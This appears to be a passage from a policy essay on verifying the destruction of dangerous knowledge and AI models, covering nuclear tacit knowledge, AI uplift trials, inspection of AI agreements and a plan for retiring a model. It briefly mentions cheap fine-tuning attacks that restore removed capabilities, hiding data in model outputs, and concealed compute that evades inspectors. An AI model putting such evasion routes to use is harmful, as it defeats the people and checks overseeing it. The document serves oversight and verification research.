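There is also some bias in the other direction, because some leaks and rediscoveries stay hidden too. Public-key cryptography counts as a rediscovered secret only because GCHQ announced its earlier work in 1997. Until then, the public record showed only a new invention from Stanford. The public didn't learn of Theodore Hall's spying for about 50 years.

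A secret can also be kept from one group while another learns it. Thousands of people worked on breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the public heard little about it until 1974. But one of those workers, John Cairncross, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union while he was there.

The studies by Gross and by Ablon and Bogart are valuable because they include information that stayed secret. Gross found that the patents' new vocabulary rarely appeared in print while the secrecy orders were in force. Over the 14 years of RAND's data, outsiders found 40% of the flaws, and more than half were still unknown to the public at the end. Some of those had been in the stockpile for only a short time, so more will have come out since.

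Leaks occasionally expose a hidden stockpile and let outsiders check it. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the collection, a rediscovery rate of 20%. They advise treating this figure sceptically. With so few flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 70%.

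Secrecy may have served its purpose even if the information eventually gets out. IBM's designers wanted to keep a powerful attack away from people who might use it on other ciphers, and they apparently kept it out of the open literature for 16 years. A software flaw may stay secret until the program that contains it is no longer used. The hydrogen bomb is a less reassuring example. The United States tested its first in 1952, 27 years before Morland's article, but by 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all built their own.

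How much a delay helps depends on how long the information stays dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, even a six-month delay could help a great deal if somebody uses the time to fix those flaws. A bomb design from 1945 would still work today, so a six-month delay would hardly matter.

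## Has dangerous knowledge ever been lost?

A bomb design from 1945 is useful only to people who can build from it, and the original builders may never have written down everything needed to do so. Any skills they didn't record could be lost even if the documents survived.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued in 1995, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, compares a weapons designer's skill to riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride couldn't explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. People carry this tacit knowledge, and if they die without training successors, later builders would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the old documents.

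The longer version, reprinted by MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*, suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough. It also raises a problem for verification. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of making flint tools, but they can't be sure whether it is the original skill or a new one that gives similar results.

### What designers and their rivals had to learn

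In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. An early plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff was about 3,000. Some had come to purify plutonium, a job originally planned for elsewhere, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

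MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer simulations couldn't replace judgement, which came from years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing designs tested. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, says that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 good designers at the height of the Cold War.

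The designers had a motive to say this, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem but report that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement either. The interviews also suggest that people can lose a skill without noticing. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, some older staff left and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how weapons change with age.

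The third kind of evidence comes from countries that built a nuclear bomb after the United States. If written information were enough to build one, the countries that had it should have been much faster.

| Country | Help with weapon design | Years from start to first atomic test | Years from then to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | Stolen description of the American bomb | 4 | 4 |
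| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 | 5 |
| France | None known | 5 | 8 |
| China | A little Soviet data | About 9 | 3 |

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet team, later said that even with Klaus Fuchs's description they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times more.

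The British had to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so they compiled a manual from memory, although Fuchs, who was on the British team, had secretly taken some papers. In 1944 planners expected Britain's whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. China had less to start from, but the Chinese could still read and use shredded papers that two Soviet weapons designers left behind when they departed in 1960.

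These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because each programme also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more people and money than the design did. Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from these histories how long the design work alone would have taken.

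The test results are mixed evidence. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed embarrassingly, but they had chosen to depart from the Los Alamos designs, and that would have been risky for anyone. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede counts against their argument. It also counts against their argument that three of the four later countries moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had.

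Pakistan is a better case for their view. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete, successfully tested design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed, along with computer programs, and searched the open literature thoroughly. After about 15 years it still had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced it onto a harder route.

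MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the protection. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible. They could hire people with related skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. They might also settle for a crude device that needs less skill, a possibility that MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research doesn't rule out. The Nth Country Experiment can't settle that last point because it ended with a design on paper.

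Dennis's conclusion is more modest and better supported by the evidence. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but lacking that knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined state.

### Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the production facilities in the 1990s. In 2000 it began a programme to extend the warhead's life, which required more Fogbank.

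According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the manufacturing process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the old facilities except for a small pilot plant.

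The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and between 2003 and 2004 the agency had no money for the pilot plant. It dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late.

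GAO puts the cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. People often quote the total as the cost of losing the knowledge, though less than a third of it went on solving the production problems.

It is also debatable how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the auditors found terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The auditors do mostly criticise management, and they note that the factory's late opening matches the programme's delay almost exactly. But the NNSA needed those two years of practice only because it no longer knew how to make the material. Better managers would still have had to relearn the process, though they would have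 done so on schedule.

The loss was also temporary. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* said that the government had resolved all its problems with Fogbank. Nobody had tried to destroy the knowledge, and the government had money, a pilot plant and presumably plenty of old warheads containing the material. Recovery would have been harder for a country that deliberately burned its records and scrapped its warheads, but we can't estimate how much harder from this episode.

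### Keeping a skill alive

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 but has tried to stay ready to resume them. Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, treats this as a test of whether a state can give up a dangerous activity and keep the ability to restart it. His *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) distinguishes weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but everything needed to restart it remains, from strong decline, in which the equipment is gone and the people who knew how to use it have left.

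A presidential directive of 1993 required the government to be able to conduct a nuclear test within two to three years. The test site ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call on. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on only six to ten months for a simple test. But a 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University concluded the country would struggle to meet its deadlines, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired senior Los Alamos official, who believed the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

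Both sides are partly guessing, since exercises can't show how a real test would go. Former weapons officials may also overstate how much skill has been lost, because the claim supports bigger budgets. Still, a rich government ordered its staff to preserve a skill and couldn't convince its own experts that it had succeeded.

Governments can slow such losses if they spend enough. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke, whose 2012 study Ritchie discusses, describe how the weapons laboratories responded to the end of testing by building expensive new research facilities and relying on simulation, so that a new generation learned to judge weapons differently. This partly answers MacKenzie and Spinardi. The old skill may well disappear with the people who had it, but an organisation can develop another that serves much of the same purpose, as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

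A state that wanted to disarm could let its weapons knowledge fade by closing plants, ending recruitment and letting specialists retire. In the 1990s, after the United States shut the Rocky Flats weapons plant, officials estimated that moving its work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, because a state willing to spend whatever time and money it takes will probably get nuclear weapons again. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by how difficult and expensive it would be to rearm.

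People who leave a programme can also take their skills elsewhere. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped fund science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. The work made them less likely to sell their knowledge abroad, but they still had that knowledge.

### Could an AI model replace the teacher?

Tacit knowledge protects a secret only if learners can't easily get that knowledge elsewhere. Some of it gets built into machines. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. AI models might speed this up by putting experts' skill into words or coaching a beginner through each failure.

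*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested the coaching in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had equipment and materials but no protocols or teacher. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

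The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two success rates is

$$RR = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

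There were some signs that the AI helped a little. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55% succeeded. The AI group also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a typical improvement of 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

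The internet group's result in cell culture counts against the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half of the beginners in that group completed the task with no mentor and no AI. The researchers had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching a skilled person on video may be a fair substitute for standing next to one. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder. The participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps into one project, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they could have done the whole job alone.

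AI helps much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as well as they could.

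The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and expect that better interfaces and laboratory automation could change them.

Researchers are also trying to turn tacit knowledge into text. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote out the unspoken methods of expert tutors, and novice tutors then used these guidelines to respond to students' mistakes. Tutoring consists of words, so it is easier to put into text than manual work. But where this succeeds, a skill that would have disappeared when its holders retired is preserved in a file that anyone can copy.

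### Checking that a skill has gone

An inspector can see some of the signs that a skill is fading, such as closed plants, ageing staff and discontinued exercises. Testing the skill directly is harder, because a state that wanted to look harmless could tell its engineers to fail when asked to use it. Fogbank is a convincing case of lost knowledge because the NNSA badly wanted to succeed and had nothing to gain from a public failure.

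What the inspector can estimate is how long it would take to recover the skill. This is useful if rebuilding takes longer than it takes outsiders to notice and respond:

$$T_{\text{rebuild}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

If relearning and rebuilding would take five years, and other states would notice within two and need one more to act, those states would have two years to spare. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue similarly that after a long enough gap, intelligence agencies might well detect an attempt to recreate nuclear weapons before it succeeded, especially if it had to produce new plutonium or enriched uranium. All three of these times are estimates that change, so an inspector would have to keep revising them. AI could shorten the rebuilding time, and could make an attempt harder to notice if it allowed a smaller team to do the work.

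The same reasoning is not very reassuring about AI models. The fine-tuning attacks on filtered models described earlier cost less than $100 in computing time, and outsiders would not see them happening. Weapons designers also retire and forget, whereas a stored copy of a model's weights will work as well in 30 years as it does today, provided the disk is still readable.

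## What standard of proof is realistic for weights, datasets and capabilities?

Rebuilding time is a natural standard for disarmament, where the worry is that a state will rearm. Other fields use different standards, and each suits a different one of the four claims about destroyed information.

People who erase disks aim to make recovery infeasible for a stated level of effort. This standard suits the claims that a carrier is empty and that nobody can recover the information from what its holder kept. Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct and complete, which is the right standard for claims about other copies. A third standard, how long it would take to rebuild what was destroyed, is the only one that addresses the claim that nobody can produce the information again. It is no use if a copy survives, since someone with a hidden copy of a model can have it running within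 minutes.

Arms control also relies on detection probability, the chance that inspections will catch a cheat. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 proposal for checking what AI data centres are doing, applies it to random audits. If a share $p$ of a data centre's outputs break the rules, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives, for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

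If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs break the rules. If they check 10,000 and find none, that limit falls to 0.03%, however large the data centre is.

Random checks are reassuring about a regular practice but not about a single act. The key to an encrypted model would fit in one output. If a data centre produces a million outputs a day, 10,000 random checks have only a 1% chance of including it.

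### How much doubt to accept

None of these standards settles how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, while the United States was asking for seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should live with, and neither came from a technical expert.

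Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have brought certainty. If 50 tremors a year looked suspicious (an invented figure) and one of them was a bomb, inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. Besides the number of inspections, the governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

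Politicians could also exploit real technical doubts. A state can muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. The physics limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it didn't determine how much risk to accept.

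No agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, as Harack and colleagues point out, and states have accepted very different amounts of proof. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors worked at each other's missile plants, and certainty was fairly high. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system at all, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. By that logic, a regulator should ask for much more proof about a model that could help someone build a weapon than about a photo app's face-recognition software.

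Stronger proof requires more access, and an inspector with enough access to look for hidden copies can also learn a company's or a state's other secrets. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and critics then demand more access. He recommends that the two sides jointly test verification methods, against kinds of cheating agreed in advance, before either commits to a position.

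### What AI inspectors could check

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Most published proposals for checking an agreement to slow development rely on AI chips, which inspectors can count.

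In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that inspectors could begin almost at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods they review need years of research, but they argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Physical access takes a lot of staff time. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which averages little more than two per facility.

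Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also nearly ready, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret training project might need hundreds of staff, any of whom could talk, while one person can hide a memory stick.

Opinions differ about how soon new hardware could help. Harack and colleagues expect new security features inside AI chips to take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace the chips already in use. They think separate devices, such as monitors on network cables, might take only several months of concentrated work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more cautious view. It says cheats could probably get round both until researchers have made substantial progress on a list of open problems. Some testing has begun.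 Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot with network monitors on a rack of AI servers, and another company's test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful.

Researchers disagree more deeply about whether rivals could ever trust the same chip. One of the two main designs by Harack and colleagues uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. *If you can't trust then verify* treats chips that both sides trust as probably unworkable. It instead proposes splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable so that each side can examine the same signal with its own electronics. A rival that doesn't trust the chip that held a key has little reason to believe the key has been deleted.

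Finding hidden computers is the hardest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that enforcement would fail there first. Known chips are easier to control, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 leading AI chips by its cooling equipment, unless its owner has disguised it. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. But a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Researchers can use public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough effort.

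These limits are worse for deletion than for training, because one server may be enough to run a copy that a state should have destroyed.

### The three targets compared

The table shows how the best available evidence changes with the target and with the party that claims to have destroyed it.

| | Weights | Dataset | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence obtainable | Records of every copy since training began, destroyed keys, and inspected storage | The same, plus a list of everyone who received the data and every model trained on it | Failed attempts by outside testers to restore it, with full access to the weights |
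| Whom the verifier must trust | Makers of the security hardware, and staff who handled readable copies | The collector and every recipient | The testers, and whoever confirms that they received the right model |
| What stays unproved | That nobody took a readable copy | That nobody kept a copy or can collect the same material again | That a better attack would fail, or that no other model can do the same |
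| Honest company | The main risk is a forgotten backup | The main risk is a forgotten recipient or derivative | The main risk is a weak test |
| Dishonest company | Former staff, emails and seized computers may expose a copy | The same, and recipients may contradict the company | The company may keep the original model |
| Rival state | Evidence covers only sites that outsiders helped to guard | Evidence rarely goes beyond declared sites | Evidence covers only the model the state hands over |

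An honest company benefits most from better procedures, because it wants to find its own mistakes. A dishonest one is harder to check, but a court can seize its computers and question its employees under oath. Nobody can do that to a rival state, which may also own the chip factory and employ the people who would otherwise report violations.

Evidence is weakest for capabilities. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Research into how models work internally hasn't yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study adds that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

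### Retiring one model

Suppose a company plans to train a model for biology research that it will never release. Before training starts, it agrees with a national regulator on how it will eventually destroy the model. The plan could look like this:

| Step | Published basis | Claim it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every saved copy from the first day of training | Nuclear inspectors' rules on complete declarations | No other copy exists | Copies made outside the recorded system |
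| Encrypt everything that leaves the training machines, using one key from each side | Two-key design by Harack and colleagues | No other readable copy exists | Readable weights inside the machines |
| Destroy keys and storage media in front of witnesses | US guideline on media sanitization and the IEEE 2883 standard | This carrier is empty, and nobody can recover the model from the encrypted copies | Keys and media missing from the list |
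| Overwrite the machines' memory and check the result | Proofs of secure erasure | This carrier is empty | The small part that the check can't cover |
| Keep access logs, backup lists and hashes | Nuclear inspectors' use of old operating records | No other copy exists | Entries that someone falsified at the time |
| Review the case on a fixed date | Rebuilding-time standard from disarmament | None, but it updates the estimate of how soon someone could produce the model again | Secret projects elsewhere |

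Only the destruction of keys and media follows standards that organisations already use for computer storage. Proofs of erasure exist as protocols and prototypes, and the two-key design exists only on paper. Better record-keeping may also need new equipment. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a proposal for chips to take occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, or short hashes of them, which a verifier could compare with the company's list. The study rates the proposal's feasibility as medium, at one to five years away.

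The two-key design does the most to deal with unlisted copies. Hardware at the edge of the data centre encrypts every outgoing file with keys from both the company and the regulator, so neither can read a copy alone. Harack and colleagues suggest it for controlling copying, but it would also help with deletion. When the company retires the model, the regulator destroys its key in its own building, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, listed or not. The regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's word. The company would have to accept that the regulator could ruin the model by losing the key.

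But the regulator still has to trust the hardware, and somebody inside the data centre might get a readable copy out. Harack and colleagues warn that an owner could hide data in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where it would look like noise.

A record complete enough for inspectors to replay the training run could also let someone else recreate the weights. Once the inspectors have finished, the company should destroy the parts that make a replay possible and keep only those that show who copied what and when. It also needs to deal with any smaller models it trained on the retired model's answers, since they may have some of its abilities.

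At the end, the regulator can estimate the remaining risk. Let $u$ be the initial chance that someone took a readable copy, and let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the chances that log audits, staff interviews and a search would each reveal it. If the checks are independent and find nothing, the chance that a copy exists is

$$P = \frac{u\,m}{u\,m + 1 - u}, \qquad m = (1-d_1)(1-d_2)(1-d_3)$$

If $u$ is 10% and the three detection chances are 50%, 30% and 40%, the checks together would miss a copy 21% of the time, and the risk falls from 10% to about 2.3%. These inputs are guesses, but they show how weak checks add up. If the person who took the copy also managed the logs, the audit is worthless and the risk falls only to about 4.5%. So it matters that the people who keep the logs have no access to the model.

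The review date accounts for changes outside the company. If training costs keep halving every eight months, matching a $300 million model would cost about $38 million after two years. It might therefore be sensible to check after two years whether others have built a comparable model, whether the cipher is still secure, and whether any former employees have come forward.

### Can a certificate do harm?

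Critics could object that a certificate creates false confidence, so people stop looking for copies. Partial evidence can easily mislead them. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) tested ways to remove one fact from a language model's working memory, which holds the text it is currently processing. Blocking the model's access to the fact stopped it from revealing the fact in all 40 test cases, but this did not show that its memory matched that of a run that had never processed the fact. Returning to an earlier saved state and continuing without the fact produced a match in every case checked. A tester who looked only at the answers would have rated the two methods equally.

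A narrower certificate would reduce the danger. It could list the drives and keys destroyed, the kind of attacker the erasure should withstand, the claims nobody checked, and an expiry date. A press office could still quote only the favorable parts, but a regulator or journalist could compare the quotation with the full certificate.

The opposite mistake is to reject any deletion that can't be proved with certainty. A company that gets no credit for destroying a model may keep it, and somebody could steal any copy it keeps. Suppose a company stores a model at 20 sites, each with an independent 2% chance of a theft in any year. The chance of at least one theft that year is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Erasing the copies at 19 of the sites lowers it to 2%, even if nobody outside the company believes the copies are gone.

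Anyone who wants to draw stronger consequences from a deletion should have to provide more proof of it. A false certificate can still do harm, so a regulator can welcome the erasure of a model and refuse to relax any safeguard that would be needed if a copy survived.

### Destroying a model or never making it

It may be better to stop dangerous models from being built. Harack and colleagues favour controls early in the process, and compare this to regulating coal and steel instead of tanks. Large training runs need advanced chips. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Governments could start with the export controls they already have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, among other checks, estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal, and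 presents such checks as practice for future AI agreements.

Preventing a large training run is probably easier to verify than destroying the result, because the run needs many chips for a long time, while a copy of the result can sit unused in a drawer. Chip controls do much less about small amounts of further training. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly

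$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (305 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, about 8,000 times fewer. One chip could do that in around 11 hours, so an inspector would have little chance of noticing.

Limiting access is another alternative to destruction. A company can keep a dangerous model in one guarded data centre and let a few approved people send it questions. This preserves the model's benefits, and an inspector can confirm that the guarded copy is still there, which is easier than confirming that no copies exist. But the security has to hold for as long as the model is dangerous, and a later owner or government may relax the rules. If nobody needs the model any more, destroying it ends that risk for the guarded copy.

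Whether to destroy a model depends partly on timing. A company that limits access from the first day of training and keeps good records will have much better evidence if it later destroys the model. Once the weights have been public for a year, destroying the developer's own copies achieves almost nothing, and the money would be better spent fixing the software that the model can attack.
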